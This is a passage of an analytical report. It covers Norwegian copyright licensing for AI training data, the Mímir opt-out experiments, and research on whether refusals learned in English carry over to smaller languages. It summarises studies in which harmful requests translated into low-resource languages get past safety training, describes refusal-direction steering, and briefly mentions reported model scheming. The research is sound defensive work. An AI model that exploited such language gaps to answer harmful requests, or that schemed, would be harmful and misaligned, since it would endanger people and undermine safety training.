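The newspaper agreement was meant to be a first step. Kopinor and the library have also negotiated an agreement on books, but it cannot take effect without funding. The government's 2027 budget proposal, presented on 7 October 2026, contained no money for it, according to an op-ed Kopinor published a week later. The op-ed protests against the abrupt stop to this expansion into books, but the second year of newspaper funding is in place.

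The op-ed's three writers lead Kopinor, the Norwegian Publishers' Association and the association of non-fiction writers and translators. Their members stand to be paid if the book agreement goes ahead, so they are not neutral about its importance. They argue that newspapers cannot replace books, which offer long connected texts, complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and a wider range of styles. That is a reasonable claim about what a corpus contains, but experiments are needed to show whether books also improve a model enough to justify the price. The writers do not discuss refusals.

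The minister for culture, Lubna Jaffery, does not appear to have answered the op-ed publicly. The government's proposal was not the final budget. The Labour Party and four other parties agreed on changes on 25 November and confirmed the deal on 7 December in *Budsjettavtale om statsbudsjettet for 2027* (Arbeiderpartiet, Sosialistisk Venstreparti, Senterpartiet, Rødt og Miljøpartiet de Grønne, 2026). They also committed to negotiating the revised budget that normally follows in spring. Unless the deal or the revised budget provides the money, the library cannot start using the books under the agreement in 2027.

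A lack of funding can keep text out of a model's training data, just as an opt-out can. The organisations representing Norwegian authors and book publishers have agreed terms, but the books remain unavailable because nobody has paid for them. If a future Norwegian model has a weak command of literary or technical language, it would be wrong to blame refusal by rightsholders.

The newspaper agreement is more secure, at least for now, because neither side can end it before 1 January 2028 unless there is a serious breach or a major change in circumstances. The price rises with inflation. After the first two years, the state decides whether to continue, while MBL wants to assess the terms and the payment. Greger reports that MBL and the journalists' union both expect the arrangement to continue.

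### How other countries obtain text

The Dutch project GPT-NL is the closest parallel. The research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, are building a model from scratch with government money. In 2025 Dutch news publishers and the news agency ANP agreed to supply their archives. Owners of protected text are to receive a share of the income from paid licences to the model. Publishers that don't want to take part can decline to sign, so GPT-NL has less need for an opt-out procedure.

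Kopinor claims that Norway has the first publicly funded payment to rightsholders for training open models. This is easier to defend than the broader claim by Dag Idar Tryggestad, head of the Norwegian journalists' union, who told Greger that no other country had done what Norway did. Dutch publishers had already agreed to supply text for a national model, GPT-NL. Norwegian newspapers take less risk because they get a fixed sum even if nobody uses the models, whereas Dutch publishers earn more only if customers pay for GPT-NL.

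Switzerland's Apertus relies on public data, and its developers deleted websites that had opted out, even from old crawls. They do not pay publishers for withheld text, so a publisher that objects has nobody to negotiate with and no financial incentive to opt back in.

Danish Dynaword includes only text with open licences, such as legal documents and parliamentary debates. Newspaper opt-outs have little effect on it, since most protected news was never included. However, a developer who uses only this collection starts without the edited prose that Norway is paying for.

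In 2023 Iceland's government and the Icelandic language technology company Miðeind partnered with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. Around 40 volunteers compared and corrected the model's answers, which OpenAI used as human feedback in training. Iceland also has a large text collection, the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, whose makers obtained permission from media companies and other owners. Partnering with a global developer can improve the models people already use, which the Norwegian agreement cannot do directly, but a foreign company then decides how to use what it receives.

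None of these four efforts seems to have published a separate budget for safety data in its own language. The Apertus developers tested their finished models for safety, including in languages other than English. Iceland's volunteers worked mainly on language quality, though their method of correcting a model's answers could also teach it when to refuse.

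## What withheld text does to a model's command of the language

The Mímir experiment is the closest existing test of how opt-outs affect a model's command of a small language. Norwegian researchers trained similar models with and without text that publishers control, then compared how well they handled Norwegian. The experiment began after rightsholders' organisations demanded compensation from the government in November 2023 for the use of their works in AI training. The culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what those works contribute to a model, and the library worked with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. According to the National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024), the team had six months for everything from collecting text to writing the final report.

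### How the experiment worked

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes two collections of text. The base collection has 40.1 billion words from the open web, Wikipedia, government reports, program code, and books and newspapers that are out of copyright or covered by older agreements. The extended collection adds 18.1 billion words from protected books and 9.1 billion from protected newspapers. The library could supply most of this because publishers must deposit their works with it, and it has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers. The rightsholders consented to the experiment.

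The team trained four main 7-billion-parameter models. Two were trained from scratch, one on each collection. The other two started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, and continued training, again one on each collection. All four trained on the same number of tokens, about 270 billion, which took about three passes through the base collection and about two through the extended one.

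To find out which kinds of text helped, the team further trained the from-scratch base model on nine selections of protected text, such as newspapers only or fiction only. They also fine-tuned the four main models on the student-written examples that NorwAI used. They tested all 17 models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills such as reading comprehension, world knowledge and translation. Each skill has a score from 0 to 100. The total is the sum of the nine scores, but it is only a rough guide because it combines very different measures.

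### Protected text compared with a head start

| Main model | Without protected text | With protected text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 414.0 | 441.8 | 6.7% |
| From Mistral 7B | 480.3 | 483.0 | 0.6% |
| From scratch, then fine-tuned | 445.4 | 458.4 | 2.9% |
| From Mistral 7B, then fine-tuned | 503.4 | 503.9 | 0.1% |

Adding protected text raised the score of the model trained from scratch by 28 points. Starting from Mistral instead raised the score by 66 points without any protected text, and adding protected text to the Mistral-based model raised its score by less than 3 more points. De la Rosa and colleagues are not sure that a difference this small is statistically significant.

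Mistral 7B scored 448 before any of this training, slightly more than the model trained from scratch on data that included all the protected books and newspapers. It was far better at reading comprehension and world knowledge but much worse at Norwegian summaries, scoring 10 against the other model's 41.

De la Rosa and colleagues suggest two explanations for why protected text mattered so little to the models built on Mistral. These models may have already learned from so much text that more of it brought diminishing returns. Or Mistral's undisclosed training data may have already included similar material, perhaps even some of the same Norwegian articles. If the second explanation is right, part of the models' head start came from text that publishers might want to withhold, and it could shrink if foreign developers began to respect opt-outs.

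The small gain for the Mistral-based models is the more relevant result today, because Norwegian developers now usually start from a foreign model, as the National Library did with Borealis. A model must understand a harmful request before it can refuse it, and the closest skill tested in the experiment is reading comprehension. Protected text raised that score from 38.0 to 39.4 in the models trained from scratch and from 52.5 to 52.8 in those built on Mistral.

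### Newspapers helped more than novels

The nine selections differed a good deal in their effect on the from-scratch base model.

| Protected text added | Billion words | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.5% |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | +5.2% |
| Books written in Norwegian | 13.4 | +3.4% |
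| Non-fiction | 12.4 | +3.2% |
| All books | 18.1 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.4% |

Training on newspapers alone gave better results than training on all the books, with half as many words. The gain came from two skills. Translation rose from 42 to 53, and Norwegian language, which covers comma placement, grammar correction and idioms, rose from 38 to 58. The newspaper model lost about 5 points across the other seven skills combined. Better punctuation is unlikely to affect whether a model refuses a request.

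Fiction made the models' writing more varied but left them worse at grammar and punctuation than the other selections did. The National Library of Norway calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Nobel laureate known for novels with hardly any full stops. De la Rosa and colleagues write that only fiction lowered the total score, but their scores also show a slight fall for translated books.

This is weak evidence that novels are bad for language models, because the researchers had no good test of creative writing. They also repeated the small fiction collection more than five times during the extra training, compared with about twice for newspapers. The timing may also have mattered, since the fiction came at the end. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how far individual texts moved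 English models towards their final state. Literature contributed most early in training, and scientific and technical text became more useful later.

### Amount of text against quality of text

Mímir shows that adding text helped, but not fully why. The extended collection is 42 billion words larger than the base collection, but only 27 billion of those words come from protected books and newspapers. The other 15 billion are mostly foreign-language text and code, which the team added to keep the balance between languages the same. The 6.7% gain therefore reflects more text of several kinds as well as better Norwegian text. To separate these effects, the team would have needed a third collection, as large as the extended one but without protected works.

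The tests of newspapers, fiction and other selections have a different weakness, because those nine models received 10,000 more training steps than the base model, and no model received the same extra training on unprotected text. Comparing the selections with one another is more reliable. In those comparisons, the type of text clearly mattered more than the number of words.

The experiment may also understate how much a complete withdrawal would harm a model's command of the language. The base collection already had 3.3 billion words of newspapers, plus whatever news the web crawls had picked up, so even the models "without" protected text had learned from a lot of journalism. The library notes that the team could have removed one type of text at a time from the extended collection and trained a new model on each remainder. That would have been closer to a real opt-out but needed about five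 times the computing power.

A small, real opt-out followed. After seeing the results, some rightsholders demanded a new interpretation of the older agreements that had let the library use their newspapers. The team removed about a billion words, roughly 2.5% of the base collection, and trained new models on the rest. De la Rosa and colleagues describe the new models' performance as on par with the originals'.

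### Bias and truthfulness, but not refusals

One of the nine skills combined fairness and truthfulness. The team wrote new questions to detect bias about race, religion, gender, age and other traits and used a Norwegian test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

Protected text had no consistent effect on the models' command of the language. It lowered the score from 53.5 to 51.0 in the models trained from scratch and raised it from 51.3 to 54.6 in those built on Mistral. When the researchers ranked the models task by task instead of averaging their scores, the order reversed in both pairs.

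None of the 28 tasks measured toxicity or refusals. A refusal test would have shown little anyway, because the models had no safety training, only the students' examples. Mímir is therefore evidence only about the second claim in the chain, that a reduced collection weakens a model's command of the language.

### Models with and without opted-out web pages

Researchers have tested web opt-outs more directly in English. Fan and colleagues, who measured how much English text opt-outs remove, also trained models to find what they call the data compliance gap, meaning the performance a developer gives up by respecting opt-outs. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Their average scores on ten general tests were almost identical:

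- 42.5 for the model trained on all the text
- 42.8 for the model trained without opted-out websites
- 42.6 for the model trained without opted-out websites or news publishers

The losses appeared in narrower areas. The model trained without opted-out sites was worse at rejecting deliberately altered facts, which the researchers link to the missing newspapers. They also took a model trained only on permitted text and gave it another 100 billion tokens of training, with or without opted-out medical websites. Including those sites raised its score on medical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of public health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring opted-out news sites made no clear difference.

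The nearly identical averages may not carry over to Norwegian. English has so much text that a developer can replace each missing page with another and still reach 100 billion tokens. A developer who loses Norwegian pages may have to repeat the remaining ones or use text in other languages. The models tested were also small, and Fan and colleagues warn that larger ones might show a bigger gap.

Their study covers only English, and no one seems to have published matched models that show how much web opt-outs weaken a model's command of each language. The developers of *Apertus* removed opted-out pages in all their languages, but measuring the resulting loss in each one would require a twin model trained on the unfiltered text.

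Other English studies used only openly licensed text, a much stricter limit than respecting opt-outs. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on such text, and they performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with a similar computing budget. But *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared matched models and found that the Common Pile's training text gave worse results at every model size than every carefully filtered collection with mixed or unspecified licences. Another permissively licensed collection came close to a leading web collection on average, but mainly because of two tests that reward text resembling instructions. On the other nine tests, it scored 0.59 against the web collection's 0.64. The study concludes that licences alone don't predict performance, since filtering and the mix of text also matter.

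Removing books from the training data can hurt even a model that has already been pretrained. *Stacked from One* (2026) compares continued pretraining with and without the pirated Books3 collection, which is no longer online. Without the books, the models were worse at predicting text. Text prediction is a more sensitive measure than most tests of practical skills, so this result does not contradict Mímir's tiny gain for the models built on Mistral.

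### NorMistral: making do with little text

Developers have several ways to make up for missing text. NorMistral-11B, which a University of Oslo team released openly, combines three of them: it builds on an existing model, adds text in related languages and repeats the text available. The team had about 24 billion words of Bokmål, 500 million of Nynorsk and 40 million of Northern Sámi (Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2025, *Small Languages, Big Models*). English has roughly a thousand times as much text as Norwegian.

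The team started from Mistral-Nemo-12B, a mainly English model, and adapted it in three stages:

1. They replaced its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The old one split an average Bokmål word into 1.79 tokens and the new one into 1.22, which makes the model faster in Norwegian.
2. They trained only the numbers that represent each token, for 1,000 steps, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. Otherwise the unfamiliar tokens could have damaged what it had already learned.
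3. They trained the whole model on 250 billion tokens.

Norwegian and Northern Sámi made up 52% of the training text. Swedish, Danish, Icelandic and Faroese made up another 31%, and the rest was English and code. To reach these shares, the team repeated the Bokmål text four times and the Nynorsk and Sámi text sixteen times. Earlier research had found that four repetitions do no noticeable harm, and the team treated sixteen as the upper limit.

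The head start from English helped again. In a preliminary trial, Samuel and colleagues trained two smaller models on the same Norwegian text, one from scratch and one starting from an existing model. The model trained from scratch scored 43.7 on a Norwegian reading test and 48.2 on quiz questions from NRK, while the other scored 64.8 and 57.9. The trial doesn't show how much the Danish and Swedish text in the final model contributed.

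Comparing NorMistral with the model it came from shows which abilities depend on local text.

| Test | Mistral-Nemo-12B | NorMistral-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, Norwegian test | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Reading comprehension, international test in Bokmål | 62.8 | 56.7 |
| NRK quiz, Bokmål | 47.4 | 63.7 |
| NRK quiz, Nynorsk | 47.2 | 71.9 |
| Translation from English to Northern Sámi | 6.5 | 50.4 |

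The additional Norwegian training barely improved reading comprehension on one test and lowered it on the other, though the original model's training data may have included the international test's questions. The model's knowledge of Norway improved enormously. The comprehension results weaken the argument that opt-outs make refusals less reliable in Bokmål, because a mainly English model can apparently understand written Norwegian quite well before a Norwegian developer trains it further. The improvement in knowledge supports the separate concern that withholding text leaves a model with little knowledge of Norwegian life.

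The original model could barely translate Northern Sámi, so the small amount of available text made a large difference. About 13 million words, close to a third of the Sámi collection, came from a new crawl of websites whose robots.txt files allowed it. If those sites had refused, the team would have had to repeat an even smaller collection during training. Samuel and colleagues could test only translation in Sámi, so it is unclear how well NorMistral understands requests in the language.

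### Translated and rewritten text

Developers can also translate English text by machine. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. This produced 125 billion tokens of Nynorsk, 79 times as many as a leading open web collection contains.

They then trained matched models on translated text and on ordinary web text in each language. Averaged over Danish, Swedish, Dutch, Italian and Portuguese, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher after the same amount of training. Translation itself may not explain the gain, since the English originals had passed stricter quality filters than the native web text.

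In Norwegian, by contrast, models trained on native text did better than those trained on translations at completing idioms and answering NRK quiz questions, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk. They also had a higher average score across 33 Norwegian tasks. The models trained on translations did better on two tests of common sense and general science adapted from English. Idahl and colleagues recommend using translations alongside native text, not as a replacement for it.

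The effect on refusals may depend on how a harmful request is worded. Translated English text can teach a model the Norwegian words for chemicals, weapons and fraud, so the model should still recognise plainly worded requests. It might not recognise a request that uses an idiom or a local nickname for a drug. That is a guess from the idiom results, because Idahl and colleagues did not test harmful requests.

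Finally, a developer can have a model rewrite the available text in new forms. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tests two ways of doing this on a small model. Rephrasing passages mainly improved language understanding, while reformatting them, which can present their facts in a more structured way, mainly improved world knowledge. The model doing the rewriting needed special training. Without it, the study's measure of how well rewriting made up for scarce text fell from 79% to 39%.

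A developer would also need a model that already writes good Norwegian, or the rewritten text would spread that model's mistakes. Faithful rewriting adds variety but no new facts. If only one local newspaper covered a story about a hospital and it has withheld its archive, a model can't learn about the story from rewritten versions of other texts.

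## How refusals learned in English carry over to other languages

Leaving books and newspapers out of training only slightly reduced the Mímir models' reading comprehension in Norwegian. Whether such a loss could affect safety depends on how well a model must know a language before refusals learned in English carry over to it. Researchers have begun to trace how this transfer happens inside models and where it fails.

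### From a Norwegian request to a refusal

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. For a model trained to refuse in English to refuse a request in Norwegian, three things have to happen along the way:

1. The model maps the Norwegian words to an internal representation of their meaning, close to the one it forms for the same request in English.
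2. It recognises from this representation that the request is harmful.
3. The recognition sets off a refusal, which the last layers put into Norwegian.

Good evidence supports the first step. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests in several languages and measured whether the activations at each layer grouped by language or by meaning. They grouped by language in the early layers, by meaning in the middle, and by language again near the end, as the model prepared its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, grouping by meaning was most dominant at layer 14 of 32. In seven models, that layer was between 43% and 68% of the way through. At such a layer, the English, Swahili and Bengali versions of a question about building a bomb group tightly together, separate from the versions of a question about starting an illegal brothel.

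Too little text in a language can make any of the three steps fail. The first fails if the model can barely interpret the words. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) sent 500 harmful requests in Hausa to Qwen2.5-7B. Their automated judge counted every answer as a refusal, but the model only looked safe because it could hardly write Hausa. The same judge rated 96% of the answers as poor Hausa, and the model often did not address the request at all.

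At the second step, a model may interpret the words correctly but miss the harm. It may also interpret the whole request correctly and still not refuse, which is a failure at the third step. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mistral model that complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. More Swahili training text might not have prevented that answer, since the model could already write coherent Swahili.

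The danger is therefore greatest when a model handles a language well enough to help with a harmful request, but not well enough for the request to trigger its safety training. A model with almost no Hausa is of little use to a criminal, and one with excellent Norwegian probably refuses much as it does in English. Opt-outs would weaken refusals only if they pushed a model into the range between these two.

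### The refusal direction

Researchers can study the later steps by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Both means are taken over the requests' activations at the same layer and the same position in the text, usually just after the request ends.

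Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. In English, harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), so the refusal direction is the difference, (4, 0). In Norwegian, the averages are (4, 6) and (1, 6), which gives (3, 0). The second number is higher in Norwegian for both kinds of request, but it cancels out in the subtraction. The two directions are parallel, and the Norwegian one is a little shorter. If a real model behaved like this, anything it had learned to do along the English direction should also work in Norwegian.

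*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 14 languages with machine-translated requests. The researchers found that the refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, and that a direction computed from English, German, Chinese or Thai largely controlled whether models refused in the other languages. When they strengthened the English direction in Gemma-2-9B, the model stopped answering any harmful requests in most of the languages. In Yoruba, the share it answered fell from 58% to 28%.

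The title claims universality only for languages in which a model already refuses reliably, and Yoruba was the exception. The method may also have favoured a positive result. Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, so in a weakly protected language the direction reflects only the requests it was inclined to refuse.

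Even with a shared direction, the model must be able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly the two separated with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are compact and far apart.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
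| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English had the clearest separation in every model. Harmful requests that a model failed to refuse tended to lie between the two groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key reason why translated harmful requests get past refusals.

The scores alone don't predict refusals. Yoruba scored higher than German in two of the three models, yet Llama answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% of those in German. According to the researchers, the harmful Yoruba requests lay close together, which raises the score, but they weren't far from the harmless ones. German is the more useful case for Norway. Llama separated harmful from harmless requests less than half as clearly in German as in English, but still refused almost every harmful request in German. This separation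 can apparently weaken a good deal before a model's behaviour changes.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so it was unclear whether its results were typical of such languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with three more languages on Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured by silhouette score, fell in nearly the same order, from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir.

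Ivanova then took a refusal direction from each language and tested how much refusals in every language depended on it. The table gives this as a share of the largest possible effect, calculated from Ivanova's published rates. A value of 1 means the remaining refusals depended entirely on the direction, and 0 means they did not depend on it at all. A negative value means the test had the opposite of the expected effect.

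| Direction taken from | Effect in English | In Belarusian | In Tajik | In Bashkir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.91 | −1.30 |

The refusal direction taken from English works in all four languages, but the one taken from Bashkir has almost no effect in English and fails even in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that a direction transfers only if the model already refuses reasonably well in the language it comes from. If so, directions from Bashkir and Tajik would not reliably control refusals in any language. This fits Bashkir better than Tajik, whose direction had a sizeable effect in Belarusian.

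The top row matters most for small languages, because developers rely on refusals learned in English carrying over to other languages. Even in Bashkir and Tajik, the few refusals that the model gives depend mostly on the English direction. What it learned in English is therefore available in these languages, but harmful requests seldom activate it. Strengthening the English direction cut the share of harmful requests answered from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

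The number of speakers does not explain the differences. Tajik has 8.4 million native speakers and Belarusian 5.1 million, but researchers place Belarusian two classes higher on a common scale of language resources. Belarusian may also benefit from its closeness to Russian, which has an enormous amount of text. Norwegian could benefit in the same way from Danish and Swedish. But Tajik does worst of all despite being close to Persian, perhaps because Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian uses the Arabic one. Ivanova did not test the effect of related languages.

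The study covers one model. Its requests are machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, not of the three languages tested. The Bashkir translations are the least certain, and a garbled request could produce poor separation even in a model that handles Bashkir well.

Some of the apparent mismatch between languages may also come from comparing them at the wrong layer of the model. Ivanova computed the directions at layer 30, but the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25.

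The same caution applies to the most pessimistic result so far. Oppong and colleagues asked how much of the English refusal direction survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their measure compares the two directions and divides by the squared length of the English one:

share retained = (English direction · other direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the invented example above, Norwegian would retain (4 × 3 + 0 × 0) ÷ (4 × 4 + 0 × 0), or 75%. In the real models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was almost always below 10% and often slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

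Oppong and colleagues took these figures from layer 16 in every model, so a signal that peaks in another layer would look weaker than it is. They also note that the models split text in some of these languages, especially Amharic, into tiny fragments, which may distort the activations whether or not the text is harmful. Their evidence is correlational, and it lacks a comparison with a mid-sized language such as Norwegian, which would have been useful.

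### Shared safety pathways

A refusal direction summarises what a whole layer does. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied neurons, the single units within a layer, and how they connect. For each language, they identified the neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then traced which of these neurons act together with, or influence, those in the next layer. They call the resulting chains safety pathways. Shared safety pathways are those that English has in common with another language.

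Models tend to be safer in languages that share more pathways with English, at least among the Llama and Qwen3 models for which Miao and colleagues report the comparison. The link seems to be causal, because interfering with the shared pathways changed how often the models refused in the other languages, while interfering with the same number of randomly chosen pathways had little effect.

For refusals to carry over, English and the other language must share pathways and also use them in a similar way. Miao and colleagues found some similarity in all nine other languages they studied, and generally more in languages with more pretraining text. They suggest that languages with little text, such as Nepali, may depend more on their own safety examples. This supports a link between the amount of text and the transfer of refusals, but languages with more text also differ in many other ways, including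 how well machine translation works for them.

The study also compared safety training on English examples alone with training on English examples and their translations. Both versions updated only the neurons in the safety pathways. Each figure is the average share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on a test called MultiJail.

| Model | English examples only | English and translated examples |
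|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.4% | 8.3% |

Before this training, Gemma gave unsafe answers to 12.3% of the requests, so English examples alone achieved most of the improvement. They did much less for Qwen3, and the paper gives conflicting starting figures for that model, so it is unclear whether they helped it at all on this test. Miao and colleagues conclude that safety knowledge from English does not carry over reliably without examples in the other languages, although it did carry over in one of the two models.

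The extra examples may not have to be in the target language. Miao and colleagues also trained Gemma on all their languages except one, then tested it on the one left out. Averaged over Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali, unsafe answers fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. A developer with no Norwegian safety examples might therefore get some of the benefit from German or Swedish ones. But Gemma was also the model that learned well from English alone, and the researchers do not report the same test for Qwen3, where it would have been more informative.

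### Does the bottleneck lie in pretraining?

None of these studies changed the amount of text a model had learned from. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) draw the most direct connection between missing text and weak refusals. In *The Language Barrier*, they argue that safety training works poorly in small languages because the model saw too little of them in pretraining, and that this is hard to make up for in later training.

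The researchers translated the same safety examples into every language, so that each had an equal number. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to train it to produce answers that a second model scored more highly. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The larger languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the smaller ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh (a form of Mongolian) and Urdu. The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

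| Version of Llama 2 | Larger languages | Smaller languages |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuned on translated safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

After pretraining, the model was about equally unsafe in larger and smaller languages. The gap appeared only with safety training, which helped the larger languages about twice as much. Reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning alone, and the scoring model's errors may partly explain this. It picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in the larger languages but only 49% of the time in the smaller ones, which is about chance.

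Every language had the same number of safety examples, so Shen and colleagues conclude that the difference must come from what the model knew beforehand. This is plausible, but the examples may not have been equally good. A fairly small translation model produced all of them, and it probably translates better into French than into Kamba. The model being trained would learn less from poorly translated refusals, however much Kamba it had already read.

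The rates of harmful answers for the smaller languages are also based on few answers, because Shen and colleagues left out irrelevant ones, and only 28% of the answers in these languages were relevant after fine-tuning. The model was therefore failing mostly at the first step, understanding the request, in languages it barely knew. This is very different from the case of a model trained without a few Bokmål newspapers.

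Shen and colleagues ran one experiment in which the pretraining text changed. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with continued pretraining in several languages, on the same safety examples and compared the two.

| Languages tested | Harmful answers, Llama 2 | Harmful answers, ALMA |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 57.4% | 55.0% |
| Smaller | 70.6% | 68.2% |

The paper presents the improvement as evidence that more text in small languages eases the problem. But both groups improved by 2.4 percentage points, which is not what one would expect if the extra text had specifically helped the smaller languages.

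The extra text did not include those languages. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ALMA, lists the languages of its continued pretraining text as German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English. Shen and colleagues mention a translation collection that covers many small languages, but Xu and colleagues used it only for their chosen languages, and in a later stage than the version that Shen and colleagues tested. The experiment therefore shows that more text in some languages may slightly improve safety in others, but not what happens when a model gets more or less text in the language of the request.

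Shen and colleagues could have run such a test in Icelandic, a small Nordic language that made up 8% of ALMA's additional text, or up to 1.6 billion tokens. Sending their harmful requests in Icelandic to both models would have come close to measuring the link that this argument depends on.

### Later evidence on the bottleneck

Yang and colleagues provide the closest later evidence. They trained a small classifier on the middle layer of Qwen2.5 models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using only English, Chinese and Korean examples, and then tested it in Swahili. Its accuracy rose with the model's score on a general knowledge test in Swahili, along this curve:

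accuracy = *c* × (1 − *a* × e^(−*b* × knowledge score))

*a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. The curve fits the results closely (R² = 0.988). It climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so once a model understands a language well enough, learning more of it barely improves its ability to recognise harm.

If the same shape holds for Norwegian, the effect of an opt-out depends on where on the curve a model starts. Bokmål probably lies on the flat part, because the mainly English Mistral-Nemo could already read Norwegian well without further training in it. Northern Sámi, which the same model could barely translate, probably lies on the steep part or below it. Nynorsk probably lies nearer to Bokmål.

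But the points on the curve are models of different sizes, and larger models are better at many things besides Swahili. The curve also measures whether signs of harm are present inside the model, not whether the model refuses. A model may contain those signs and comply anyway, as ordinary safety training in the same three languages showed. That training brought unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B close to zero in those languages but left them at around 50% in Swahili. When Yang and colleagues instead tied the training to the middle layer, the Swahili figure fell to 13%, without any Swahili safety examples or changes to pretraining. Much of what looks like a pretraining bottleneck can therefore come from how developers do the safety training.

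Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) likewise found, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, that safety training in English alone also improved average safety in lower-resource European languages. These languages are closer to Norwegian's situation than Hausa or Kamba are.

Some studies that seem to support the bottleneck claim add little evidence for it. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) reports more scheming in low-resource languages, but scheming is a different behaviour from answering harmful requests, and the paper acknowledges that imperfect translations may contribute. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists uneven pretraining as one cause of weak safety, but it cites Shen and colleagues when it introduces that link, so it is not independent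 support.

The Mímir experiment has already produced pairs of models that differ in whether they were trained on protected Norwegian text, which is most of what a proper test would require. Researchers could train both models in a pair on the same English safety examples, then send them the same harmful requests in Bokmål and Nynorsk. If the model without the protected text refused less often but understood the requests equally well, the loss would have to occur in the steps after understanding. If both refused equally often, withholding that much text would have made no measurable difference to transfer.

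## How refusal rates differ between large and small languages

No one seems to have compared refusals in the paired Mímir models. Researchers have instead sent the same requests to one model in several languages and compared how often it refuses. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) cites two early results. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 answered many more harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English. The same year, Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT also gave more harmful answers in languages with less text.

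Safety research still concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the research gap between English and other languages was growing. The figures for small languages therefore come from a handful of studies, several by only one or two people. None of the studies discussed here includes Norwegian.

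### Recent system cards

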